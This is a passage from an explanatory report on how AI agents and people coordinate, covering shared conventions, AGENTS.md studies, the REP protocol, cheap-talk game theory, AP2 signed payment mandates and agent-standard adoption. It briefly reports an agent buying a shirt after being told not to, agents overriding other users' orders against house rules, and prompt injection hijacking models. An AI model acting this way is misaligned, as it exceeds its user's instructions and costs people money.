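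The human moves came from recordings of university students in an earlier study. Two people earned 51.5 points together, and a person and a model earned about 61. When both players claimed every disk, they lost 20.8 points each, which implies the disks were worth 104 points in total. A simple program that assigned each disk to the nearer player earned 65.6 or 75.7 points with the recorded human moves, depending on which side it played. Publishing this rule would probably help both people and models, and a person could learn it in a few seconds.

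The moves were recorded, so nobody could adapt to the model. The result shows that the model's choices fitted typical human choices in this game, but it doesn't show how people would respond to the model over time.

Aharon and colleagues also had a model predict where searchers would find missing hikers, using maps from 65 real cases. Of the instructions that told the model to look for places that attract people, the best one cut the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up at such a place, it cut the average error by 170 metres, from 2,580 to 2,410. GPT-5.5 saw the true location when making that judgement, so a search team couldn't know in advance which cases would benefit.

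### Building a vocabulary with a person

People and models that start with different habits may still develop shared ones by working together. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten abstract figures made of simple shapes. One player described a figure and the other had to find it in a grid. They played 50 turns, and after each one they both saw the right answer and swapped roles.

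| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and positions. Each style worked well between partners who shared it. When paired with a person, GPT-5 was also no more likely to reuse a description that had just worked than one that had failed.

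In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and it now reused the ones that had worked. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below the level of two people playing together. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need to interpret the figures in similar ways. For example, two players can both use short comparisons and still disagree about which figure looks like a skater.

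Models newer than GPT-5 may see figures more the way people do. The players also couldn't agree on names in advance. A shared list of ten names with pictures would have solved the problem, much as a stated coordinate scheme would have helped in the maze experiments.

### Giving both partners the same rule

The clearest evidence that a stated rule helps people comes from an older study, *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023), which trained Hanabi agents to follow a convention written in ordinary English. In one version, colour hints meant "play this card" and number hints meant "save this card"; the other version swapped the two. Both conventions are reasonable, but a player who confuses them will play the wrong cards.

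Normally, such an agent learns a value Q(a) for each action a and chooses the action with the highest value. Hu and Sadigh added a language model that read the instruction and the partner's last move, and estimated how well each action fitted, as a probability p(a). The agent then favoured the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where λ sets the weight of the instruction. If two actions are equally valuable and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, then with λ = 0.25 the first gains an advantage of 0.25 × ln 9, or about 0.55. The instruction settles arbitrary choices that Other-Play would train an agent to avoid relying on.

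Ten people then each played three games: one with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent whose rule they hadn't seen, and one with an instructed agent whose rule they had read. A game scores zero if the players make three invalid plays, so readers can work out the last column from the other two.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average of the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
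| Instructed agent, rule unknown to the person | 7.80 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, rule known to the person | 18.70 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Training the agent on the rule helped only people who had read it. Nearly all of their gain came from losing fewer games, as one would expect if the rule mainly prevented misread hints. The trial was small, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, but knowing the rule made a difference of about 11 points.

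Models also benefit from being told the local rules. In *NormGym* (2026), an agent succeeds fully only if it completes a task and follows the norms of its setting, such as who may use what and in which order. A planner that ignored norms completed every task but never succeeded fully. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of tasks but succeeded fully in only 55.3%, and the other models did worse. A model that knew the norms succeeded fully in 90.7%, and people in 88%. Opus 5 could do the tasks, so its main problem was working out the norms.

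### Announcing what the agent is doing

Even without a rule, an agent can tell its partner what it is about to do. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested this with 38 people playing Overcooked, a fast cooperative cooking game. The agent announced its current subtask, such as fetching an onion, in text or speech. The announcements didn't significantly improve performance, and people who heard them felt less of a bond with the agent.

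These announcements did not commit the agent to a subtask. It chose again at every time step, so it could say it would fetch an onion and then fetch a dish. A partner could rely on a Hanabi rule for the whole game, but on an announcement only until the agent chose a different subtask. Fernandes and Sardinha also describe an earlier Minecraft study in which status messages helped novices and explanations made experts perform worse, presumably by distracting them.

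People sometimes need no explanation of how an agent behaves. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), people did about as well with agents trained by reinforcement learning as with agents that followed rules drawn from human play. The task involved movement, so people could presumably watch their partner and adjust. In Hanabi, however, a player may lose the game before learning what a hint means. So a stated rule is probably most useful when people can't see a misunderstanding until it has done damage.

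### Questions from an agent to a person

Agents can avoid some misunderstandings by asking questions. A2A has a task state for this, and MCP has a facility called elicitation, which lets a server request information from the user through a form. The server can also direct the user to a web address, which keeps passwords and other sensitive data out of the client (Model Context Protocol, *Elicitation*, 2026).

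The user sees only the form, never the schema behind it, so people can take part in a protocol they haven't read.

Model Context Protocol also requires the client to show which server is asking, let people review and change their answers before sending them, and give them clear ways to decline or cancel. Before opening a web address, the client must show the destination and get the user's consent. The specification doesn't prescribe what the form looks like. Agent Client Protocol, a standard that connects code editors to coding agents, bases its questions on the same design and requires the same controls.

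These rules protect the user, but they don't ensure that the user understands the question. In the earlier flight example, the form offered SGF and SPI, and many travellers wouldn't know which code belongs to which Springfield. The user might guess, and the server would then receive a valid answer that looks like an informed choice. A form that showed "Springfield, Missouri" and "Springfield, Illinois" would avoid this.

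The same applies when an agent asks for confirmation. A user who sees "Proceed with booking?" can't tell whether the agent is about to place a hold or buy a ticket. "Pay $300 now for a ticket you can't refund?" makes the purchase clear, and the user can answer without knowing the protocol.

### AGENTS.md

AGENTS.md is a text file in which people tell coding agents how a software project works, including which tools to use and how to run the tests. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists it alongside MCP and A2A and describes it as a simple, open format.

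Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, report that more than 60,000 public projects have such files. They tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written one. The developers' files averaged 641 words. They raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Files that the agents wrote themselves lowered the success rate slightly, though this could also be chance.

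In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found much the same in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The context files made no measurable difference to correctness, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Agents failed because they designed or connected features badly, which a description of the project couldn't fix.

But both studies judged success by whether the code passed tests, which is a poor measure of whether agents follow a convention. Code can pass its tests and still use a different tool from the rest of the project. Gloaguen and colleagues also measured which tools the agents used. Agents used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when no file did. Use of project-specific tools rose from under 0.05 times per task to 2.5. The files therefore replaced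 the agents' habits with the project's conventions, at least for choosing tools.

Rules about dealing with others seem harder to follow. *Worse Together* (2026) gave each user an agent and had the agents place shared orders, such as a team's lunch. The researchers then added house rules to each agent's AGENTS.md, including one against changing another user's items before receiving a message from that user's agent. With the rules, teams using Claude Opus 5 kept a user's request 58% of the time, up from 44% without them, and teams using Claude Sonnet 5 kept it 61% of the time, up from 37%. Teams with a coordinator kept it 88% and 75% of the time, respectively.

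Even with the rules, agents overrode another user's items in 73% of Opus 5's runs and 58% of Sonnet 5's, and they made more than 90% of those changes before any message from that user's agent. An agent can follow a rule about uv by typing a different command, but to follow the rule about other people's lunch, it has to notice that an item belongs to someone else, stop, and wait to hear from that person's agent.

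### The burden on people

Agents can read an AGENTS.md file with little effort, but somebody has to keep it accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining such files like software configuration, and cites a guide to a skill library that contained three inconsistent counts. An outdated rule may do more harm than a missing one, because an agent that follows instructions well will follow it.

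Rules that people must remember take more effort to use. The Hanabi community's written system includes hints that point to a different card from the one they touch. Fukushima and Puphal found that when human players acted on such a colour hint, their plays failed 61 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information alone. For the most advanced trained agents in the study, the figure was 14 percentage points. People thus learned a convention from the written system that the agents had barely picked up. Yet those agents averaged 24.16 points with each other, while the human games averaged 18.52, so a richer set of conventions doesn't guarantee better play.

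A system with many conventions also gives players more to mix up. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained agents to imitate players who use such a system, and found that most of the agents' failures came from applying one convention where another belonged. The paper describes this as a very human mistake. Hu and Sadigh's participants had only a short rule to remember, which may be one reason the rule worked so well.

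Where possible, the agent should learn the person's conventions. A team that already uses uv can tell its agents so in one line, and the team has nothing new to learn. A person has to learn a new rule only when they must interpret the agent's signals, as in Hanabi.

People who are asked to confirm many actions may stop reading the requests. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, four of which are mistakes that cost $20 each, and each confirmation takes 25 cents' worth of the user's time. Confirming everything costs $25. A careful user who catches 90% of the mistakes saves $72, for a net gain of $47. A user who clicks "yes" by habit and catches only 20% saves $16, for a net loss of $9. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest actions, and these include three of the mistakes, confirmation costs $2.50 and a careful user saves $54, for a net gain of $51.50. The user is also more likely to stay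 careful with only ten requests to read.

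## What message standards leave open about plans and incentives

A valid, well-understood message doesn't settle a joint plan, make a promise credible or ensure that anyone keeps it. When a travel agent tells an assistant, "I'm holding the seat until noon on Friday," the assistant may understand exactly what it means. The two agents still have to choose a flight that suits everyone on the trip. The assistant also needs some reason to believe the travel agent, and the travel agent has to keep holding the seat even if another customer offers more for it.

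### Sharing how a decision would change

A2A lets agents report their decisions, but it has no rule for turning several agents' decisions into one plan. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes REP, a protocol that runs on top of a messaging standard and adds such a rule. Each agent sends its decision along with a "sensitivity", a statement of how the decision would change if conditions changed. In the paper's example, an agent orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved.

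Each agent also keeps a few coordination variables, such as a target stock level. A round has four steps:

1. The agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities.
2. It combines the sensitivities and updates its coordination variables, either by arithmetic or by having a language model read them.
3. It makes its own decision and sends it with a new sensitivity.
4. If the whole group must agree on one proposal, the protocol takes the median of all the agents' values.

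The Beer Game, a management exercise, shows why this might help. A retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer form a supply chain. Each sees only its own stock and its customer's orders, and deliveries take time. Small changes in what shoppers buy tend to grow as they pass up the chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

Suppose shoppers normally buy 100 cases a week and this week buy 110. Each company orders

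order = demand + k × (rise in demand since last week),

where demand is what its own customers asked for and k is an adjustment factor. With k = 1, a company replaces what it shipped and adds some stock in case the rise continues. The retailer orders 110 + 10 = 120. The wholesaler sees a rise of 20 and orders 140, and so on up the chain.

With REP, the retailer could add this to its order: "If sales stay at 110, I'll order 110 next week. If they fall back to 100, I'll order 90." The wholesaler can now tell that 120 isn't the new normal. It sets k to 0 and orders only enough to replace what it ships. If the distributor and manufacturer get similar messages, they can do the same.

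| Company | Order with k = 1 throughout | Order when sensitivities lower k to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 120 | 120 |
| Wholesaler | 140 | 120 |
| Distributor | 180 | 120 |
| Manufacturer (production) | 260 | 120 |

These numbers are invented, and they hold only if every company draws the same conclusion from the message. REP requires a message format but leaves the method of combining sensitivities optional. Two companies could receive the same sensitivity and adjust by different amounts, depending on the habits of their developers or models.

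### Results in three settings

Ayush Chopra and colleagues compared REP with a baseline they call A2A. Baseline agents sent their decisions with an explanation in ordinary language, such as "Ordering 12 units because inventory is low." All agents in both conditions were copies of Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, and the researchers ran each configuration three to five times.

In the Beer Game, customer demand doubled in the fourth of 20 rounds. Agents using REP steadied their orders within three or four rounds, while the baseline agents took more than ten. When REP combined sensitivities by arithmetic instead of with a language model, the total cost was $4,680, and the agents still achieved 86% of the saving.

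The second test had agents arrange a cinema trip. Each had its own budget and schedule and could talk only to its neighbours in a network. A sensitivity might be a number for how much a higher price would put the agent off, or a sentence explaining that price mattered more than timing. REP then took the median of the agents' values for price and time. If five agents' values for the price are $8, $10, $11, $12 and $30, the median is $11, while the $30 value would raise the mean to $14.20. With 20 agents, REP took four rounds to converge when all the agents could talk to each other, and nine in the sparsest network.

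The third test, Fishbanks, had 12 fishing companies send boats to shared waters for eight seasons. Each company profits by catching more, but together they can wipe out the fish.

| Setting | Measure | Result with REP, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Beer Game | Total cost | $4,251 instead of $7,300 (41.8% lower) |
| Cinema trip | Highest level of agreement | 70–75% instead of 35% (at least doubled) |
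| Fishbanks | Sustainability | 25.2% higher |
| Fishbanks | Health of the fish population | 28.9% higher |
| Fishbanks | Coordination | 16.1% higher |

According to the paper's abstract, improvements ranged from 41% to 100% across all three settings. The results for the Beer Game and the cinema trip fit that range, but every Fishbanks improvement falls below it. In Fishbanks, REP delayed the drop in fish numbers below the danger threshold by two seasons but did not prevent it.

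### Whether the baseline was fair

The comparison was careful in some respects. Both conditions used the same model, network and method of delivering messages, and the baseline agents could explain their decisions as well as state them.

But the baseline was only one way of using A2A, in which agents exchange just decisions and free text. A2A's specification doesn't require that limit, and the protocol can carry structured data, including REP's sensitivities, so the result compares two ways of using a messaging standard. Ayush Chopra and colleagues chose the baseline because they think it reflects how developers use such protocols today.

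REP also made three changes at once, adding sensitivities, a set of shared variables, and a step that combines information from several agents. The last two may explain most of the difference in the cinema test. The paper lists the same consensus rule for both conditions, yet it describes the baseline as having no mechanism to align the whole network. In a better comparison, agents would send their preferred price and time as plain numbers and take the median, with no sensitivities. The baseline results are also hard to reconcile. With 20 fully connected agents, agreement never passed 35%, but in a separate test of group size, the baseline converged in 7 to 10 rounds with up to 20 agents.

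In the Beer Game, too, there is an obvious alternative to REP, which is to let every company see the others' stock. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing stock information reduced but didn't eliminate the bullwhip effect among people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) tried information sharing with teams of language models, and the variance of orders fell significantly in every group. Agents using REP might still do better than agents that can see each other's stock, but Ayush Chopra and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

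The size of the benefit is also uncertain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that language models' decisions in this game can vary between runs even when demand and stock are the same, so three to five runs is a small sample. A current model might also learn more from the baseline's free text. If the retailer writes "Ordering 120, but 10 of those are to restock", a capable wholesaler has most of the information it needs.

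I think the study is reasonable evidence that agents coordinate better when a protocol specifies what to share and how to combine it, but weak evidence that sensitivities are the reason. Every agent was a copy of one model, so the tests don't show whether REP would help teams of different models, which need it most.

### When a stated plan is worth believing

In Fishbanks, a company could tell the others that it would keep its fleet small if they did the same. REP would not prevent it from then sending every boat it has. Ayush Chopra and colleagues assume cooperative agents and leave the problem of agents reporting false sensitivities to future work. If copies of Claude 3 Haiku usually do what they announce, they are still following an implicit convention, which a different model might not share.

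Whether a listener should believe an announcement depends on the payoffs. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) suggests two tests. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

Their first example is another dinner. Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and the town has several equally good restaurants. The table shows two of the restaurants, with Susan's payoff first.

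| | Roberto goes to Eatery 1 | Roberto goes to Eatery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan goes to Eatery 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Susan goes to Eatery 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Susan announces Eatery 2 and Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she should too. If she were going to Eatery 1, she would gain nothing by sending him to Eatery 2. The message passes both tests, so Roberto can rely on it. Talking can also lead to a better outcome than a focal point. If people couldn't talk, they might go to a worse restaurant by the railway station, where meeting is worth only 1 to each of them.

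The second example is a version of the Stag Hunt that the game theorist Robert Aumann analysed in 1990:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

When Artemis tells Calliope "I'll hunt stag", the message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it isn't self-signalling, because Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag even if she plans to hunt rabbits herself. That would leave more rabbits for her and raise her payoff from 7 to 8. She would therefore say "I'll hunt stag" whatever she planned. Aumann concluded that the message carries no information, and that even an agreement to hunt stag wouldn't enforce itself.

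Calliope has a lot to lose by trusting Artemis. If Artemis hunts stag with probability p, Calliope can expect 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if p is above 7/8.

The four-player Stag Hunt described earlier doesn't test Aumann's argument, because a hare hunter in that game earned the same whatever the others did and so had nothing to gain by misleading them.

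### Farrell's reply

Joseph Farrell discussed the argument in 1988, before Aumann published it. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) quotes his view that the answer depends on whether a player chooses its move before or after its message. If Artemis has already set out for the rabbits, her message can only be an attempt to mislead. If she hasn't decided yet and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best by keeping her word.

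Charness tested this with 162 people in Barcelona, using three sets of payoffs, one of them proportional to Aumann's. One player in each pair sent a written message.

| Condition | How often people made the risky "stag" choice |
|---|---|
| No message | 35% of all choices |
| Sender announces "stag", then chooses | 94% of receivers' choices after the announcement |
| Sender chooses, then announces "stag" | 52% of choices after the announcement |

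The last result was statistically indistinguishable from having no message. Talk can therefore work in Aumann's game, but perhaps not reliably. Charness also describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton with a similar game in which both players sent messages at once. Players announced the risky choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages.

These were people, and language models may behave differently. A protocol can require every agent to announce its plan before any of them can act, but it can't stop an agent from deciding earlier, and the other agents usually can't tell when it decided.

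### When promises conflict with interests

In a prisoner's dilemma, even the right order doesn't help. Farrell and Rabin describe a joint project in which each partner chooses high or low effort:

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each partner earns 1 more from low effort, whatever the other does. Susan therefore has no reason to keep a promise of high effort, and Roberto has no reason to make a high effort himself even if he believes her. In Charness's version, senders announced the cooperative choice 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were uncooperative. Clearer messages wouldn't have changed that, because the players presumably understood each other well enough.

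In a milder conflict, both parties want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Suppose two agents must share one calendar, and each would rather keep its own. If each announces its own choice, both messages are sincere, but they don't settle which calendar to use. Farrell and Rabin point out that a rigid convention can do better than talk, since bargaining may use up much of the gain from coordinating. A protocol could supply that convention, for example by giving the choice to whichever agent sent the first request. The other agent would still follow the rule, because sharing either calendar is better for it than having two.

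### Signed authorisations

In payments, one side often gains by breaking an agreement. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. It works with both A2A and MCP and uses digital signatures to record what each party agreed to. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the text and whether it has changed.

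AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls its signed authorisations mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Suppose a user wants a flight to Springfield, Missouri, but won't be available when the assistant finds one:

1. The assistant drafts limits: one seat on either of two listed flights, from one airline, for at most $300. The user reads and approves them on a screen run by ordinary code, without a language model. This produces two signed "open" mandates, which also contain the assistant's public key.
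2. The assistant puts together a booking, and the airline signs an offer that states the flight and the price.
3. The assistant signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. A hash ties them to the airline's exact offer.
4. The company that supplies the user's payment details checks the payment against the user's limits, and the airline checks the booking. Ordinary code has to do both checks.
5. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

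If the assistant tries to buy a $340 ticket, the check fails, no matter how persuasive the model's reasons are. If the airline later demands $340 for a $290 booking, the user can produce the airline's signed offer. A bank or a court can repeat the checks without trusting either agent. The 1990s researchers who wanted to define messages by public commitments needed this kind of record.

The signatures give limited evidence of what the user agreed to. In one variant, the company that provides the assistant signs the limits on the purchase in the user's place, so the signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's consent. AP2 also leaves the contents of the airline's offer to other standards. If the offer lists the seat as "held", the signature proves that the airline used that word, but not that the user understood it.

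AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every language model as a potential attacker because it assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model. The limits on a purchase cap the damage a hijacked assistant can do, but passing AP2's checks doesn't prove that the assistant chose well. An assistant that pays $290 for one listed flight when the same airline is selling the other for $180 passes every check.

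Some rules still depend on the agent to follow them. AP2 forbids an assistant from reusing an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The payment companies may reject a second purchase under the same mandate, but the specification doesn't require them to. If they don't reject it, a faulty assistant could buy two tickets, each within the limit.

An airline can sign an offer and still not fly the passenger. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that a merchant signals that it will fulfil an offer by signing it. If the merchant doesn't fulfil it, AP2 supplies evidence meant to help payment networks work out who is liable, but dispute procedures are outside the protocol's scope.

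### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using account access that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. The shop would have blocked the sale if it had required a signed mandate instead of accepting ordinary account access.

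US law may leave users to pay for purchases they didn't intend their agents to make. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the rules for electronic transfers from bank accounts presume that a payment is authorised if the consumer gave the agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Under credit card law, authorisation depends on whether the agent had actual or apparent authority, and consumers have some further rights to dispute purchases. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear these losses. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is drafting a way for card companies to share evidence of what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic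 Payments* (2026).

### What a standard can fix by itself

A published rule is enough when each party would follow it if it expected the others to. That covers the choice of restaurant or calendar, and the Beer Game if all four companies want to minimise the total cost. It doesn't cover a supply chain in which a wholesaler rations scarce stock by order size, because each retailer gains by exaggerating its order and would also gain by exaggerating its sensitivities.

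When a party profits by breaking the rule, somebody has to change the payoffs. In the joint project, low effort earns a party 1 more, so a fine f that a cheat pays with probability q removes the temptation if qf is greater than 1.

Standards can help deter broken promises by making them easier to prove. Suppose an airline has sold a seat for $300 and another customer offers $500. The airline gains $200 by breaking its promise to the first customer. If a cheated customer can prove the case 40% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $500 to deter the airline. If signed receipts raise that chance to 95%, a penalty of $211 is enough. Without a penalty, the airline still gains $200 by breaking its promise, even if the receipts prove that it did.

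Liability also affects who tries to prevent mistakes. The assistant that bought the $290 ticket chose badly rather than breaking a promise for gain, and somebody has to monitor its purchases to find out how often that happens. The provider can test and fix the model, but has less reason to if customers bear the loss. Customers can only set tighter limits, check more purchases themselves or stop using the assistant.

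## Why adoption and versions are coordination problems too

A signed offer helps a customer only if the airline, the assistant and the payment company all use the same signing standard. A protocol can replace an implicit convention only among those who adopt it. Each company's best choice of protocol depends on what its partners choose, so the choice is itself a coordination game, which companies have to play before they share a protocol.

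### Two standards and ten companies

Suppose ten companies' agents all do business with each other, so each company has nine partners. A connection is worth 2 to each side if both use an old standard, 3 if both use a better, new one, and nothing if their standards differ.

| Partners using the new standard | Payoff from the old standard | Payoff from the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 |
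| 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 27 |

If ten companies all use the old standard, one that switches alone loses everything, although all ten would gain by switching together. A company should switch only if it expects at least four of its partners to use the new standard.

Protocols have network effects, which means that a protocol becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) that when a product has network effects, users' expectations can decide whether it wins. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that an industry won't get stuck with a worse standard if every company prefers the new one and knows that the others do too, because the first to switch can count on the rest to follow. But if companies are unsure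 of each other's preferences, they may all wait for somebody else to go first.

Adoption can also split by industry. Suppose five of the companies are airlines and five are banks, and the two standards are equally good. A connection within an industry is worth 3 and one between industries is worth 1. If the airlines use one standard and the banks use the other, each company earns 4 × 3 = 12. A company that switched alone would earn only 5, so none does, even though each would earn 17 if all ten used the same standard.

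### What a gateway costs

A gateway is a program that translates between standards. Suppose a gateway costs each company 2 and preserves 80% of the value of the connections between industries. Each company then earns 12 + 4 − 2 = 14, compared with 12 without the gateway.

The gateway also makes the split more likely to last. Suppose the banks could all adopt the airlines' standard at a cost of 4 each. Without a gateway they would do so, because 17 − 4 = 13 is more than 12. With the gateway they already earn 14, so they do not switch. The ten companies earn 140 in total, when they could have earned 150.

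Translation can lose information too. If one protocol has only a single "waiting" state, a gateway can't show through that state whether a paused A2A task needs an answer or permission to charge a card. The number of translators also grows quickly, since connecting every pair among five standards takes ten.

### How the agent standards converged

The main agent standards have mostly avoided such a split. These dates come from Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, from Ghumare, from Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) and from the blog post *MCP vs A2A in 2026*:

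| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, a direct competitor, adds MCP to its software for building agents |
| 9 April 2025 | Google announces A2A |
| June 2025 | Google donates A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects |
| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merges into A2A |
| December 2025 | The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) launches within the Linux Foundation |
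| 12 March 2026 | A2A reaches version 1.0 |
| 17 August 2026 | A2A joins MCP in the AAIF |

ACP's merger fits another of Katz and Shapiro's results, that companies with small networks tend to favour compatibility. MCP and A2A could easily be hosted by the same organisation because they do different jobs.

Newer standards overlap more, and *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several, including AGNTCY and the Agent Network Protocol. Agentic Resource Discovery, which authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in summer 2026, helps agents find services. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find. Protocols also share abbreviations, so "ACP" can mean IBM's protocol, the Agent Client Protocol for code editors, or the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.

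Public bodies have mostly supported this work rather than chosen a winning protocol. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an industry-led initiative on agent standards in February 2026. In May, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) listed government organisations among the new members.

Governments could have more influence as customers. If a government contract required four of the ten companies in the example to use the new standard, the other six would gain by switching. The contract would have to bind those four at first, because each would have only three partners on the new standard and would earn more by going back to the old one.

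### Backers and users

A company deciding whether to adopt A2A needs to know how many of its partners use it. The most widely quoted figure is the number of supporting organizations, which grew from more than 50 in April 2025 to over 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

Announcing support for a protocol is close to cheap talk. A company that sells A2A products wants others to adopt A2A whether or not it relies on the protocol itself, so its announcement isn't self-signalling in Farrell and Rabin's sense. In late 2025, Google already had about 150 partners, but in Tech Brew's *How industry efforts aim to help AI agents communicate better*, the head of the agent software company CrewAI called A2A "a solution before a problem" and said that mostly "cutting-edge" clients were using it.

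Public measurements still show little use of A2A. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a probe of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid agent cards, about one per 116,000 domains. veda.ng checked 28 of the best-known consumer and business sites in August 2026 and found none.

These counts miss agents that companies run privately. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires. Cards in the older 0.3 format lack one of those fields, so the check would have rejected agents that hadn't upgraded. Some large deployments don't depend on public cards. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps.

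The evidence for MCP is much stronger. Chidambaram and colleagues found 33,319 GitHub repositories related to MCP after removing empty, inactive and toy projects. Nearly 94% of them used MCP to build something else rather than to study, extend or secure the protocol. Forkast, a news site, cites a July 2026 survey in which 41% of 100 senior engineers said their companies had MCP in production.

MCP also leads in downloads. In the 30 days to 9 August 2026, veda.ng counted 328 million downloads of MCP's Python library and 14 million of A2A's. Automated builds inflate both figures, and many programs install MCP's library only because another package depends on it. veda.ng's figure of 803 downloads for A2A's JavaScript library is for the package `a2a`, not the official `@a2a-js/sdk`.

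Many MCP servers don't last long. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active servers on the open internet in July 2026, and the number it could confirm fell by 41.6% between two scans 72 hours apart.

MCP has probably reached the point where companies adopt it because others have. A2A may have reached that point in some industries, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

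### A message in the wrong version

Companies that have adopted the same protocol must still coordinate on a version. A2A 1.0 removed a field called `kind`, which receivers used to identify an object's type, and renamed every task state.

Suppose the assistant's developer wrote a program for version 0.3 that receives task updates at a web address. The travel agent's developer upgrades to 1.0 while a booking is under way, and then the travel agent needs to ask which Springfield the user meant. The assistant's program expects an update like this:

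```json
{
  "kind": "task",
  "id": "task-81",
  "contextId": "ctx-5",
  "status": { "state": "input-required" }
}
```

Instead it receives this:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-5",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED" }
  }
}
```

The program looks for `kind` and doesn't find it. If the developer set it to ignore messages it doesn't recognise, it acknowledges the update and discards it. The travel agent has confirmation of delivery and waits for an answer, while the assistant waits for an update. Neither reports an error, and both keep waiting, like the two people in the dropped phone call who each expect the other to ring.

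Changing the program to look inside `task` wouldn't be enough. It would then compare `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` with `input-required`, find no match, and perhaps treat the travel agent as still working.

A stricter program would fail visibly. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* describes tests in which a 0.3 client stopped with an error as soon as it read a 1.0 agent card, because the agent's address had moved to a different field.

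### Agreeing on a version

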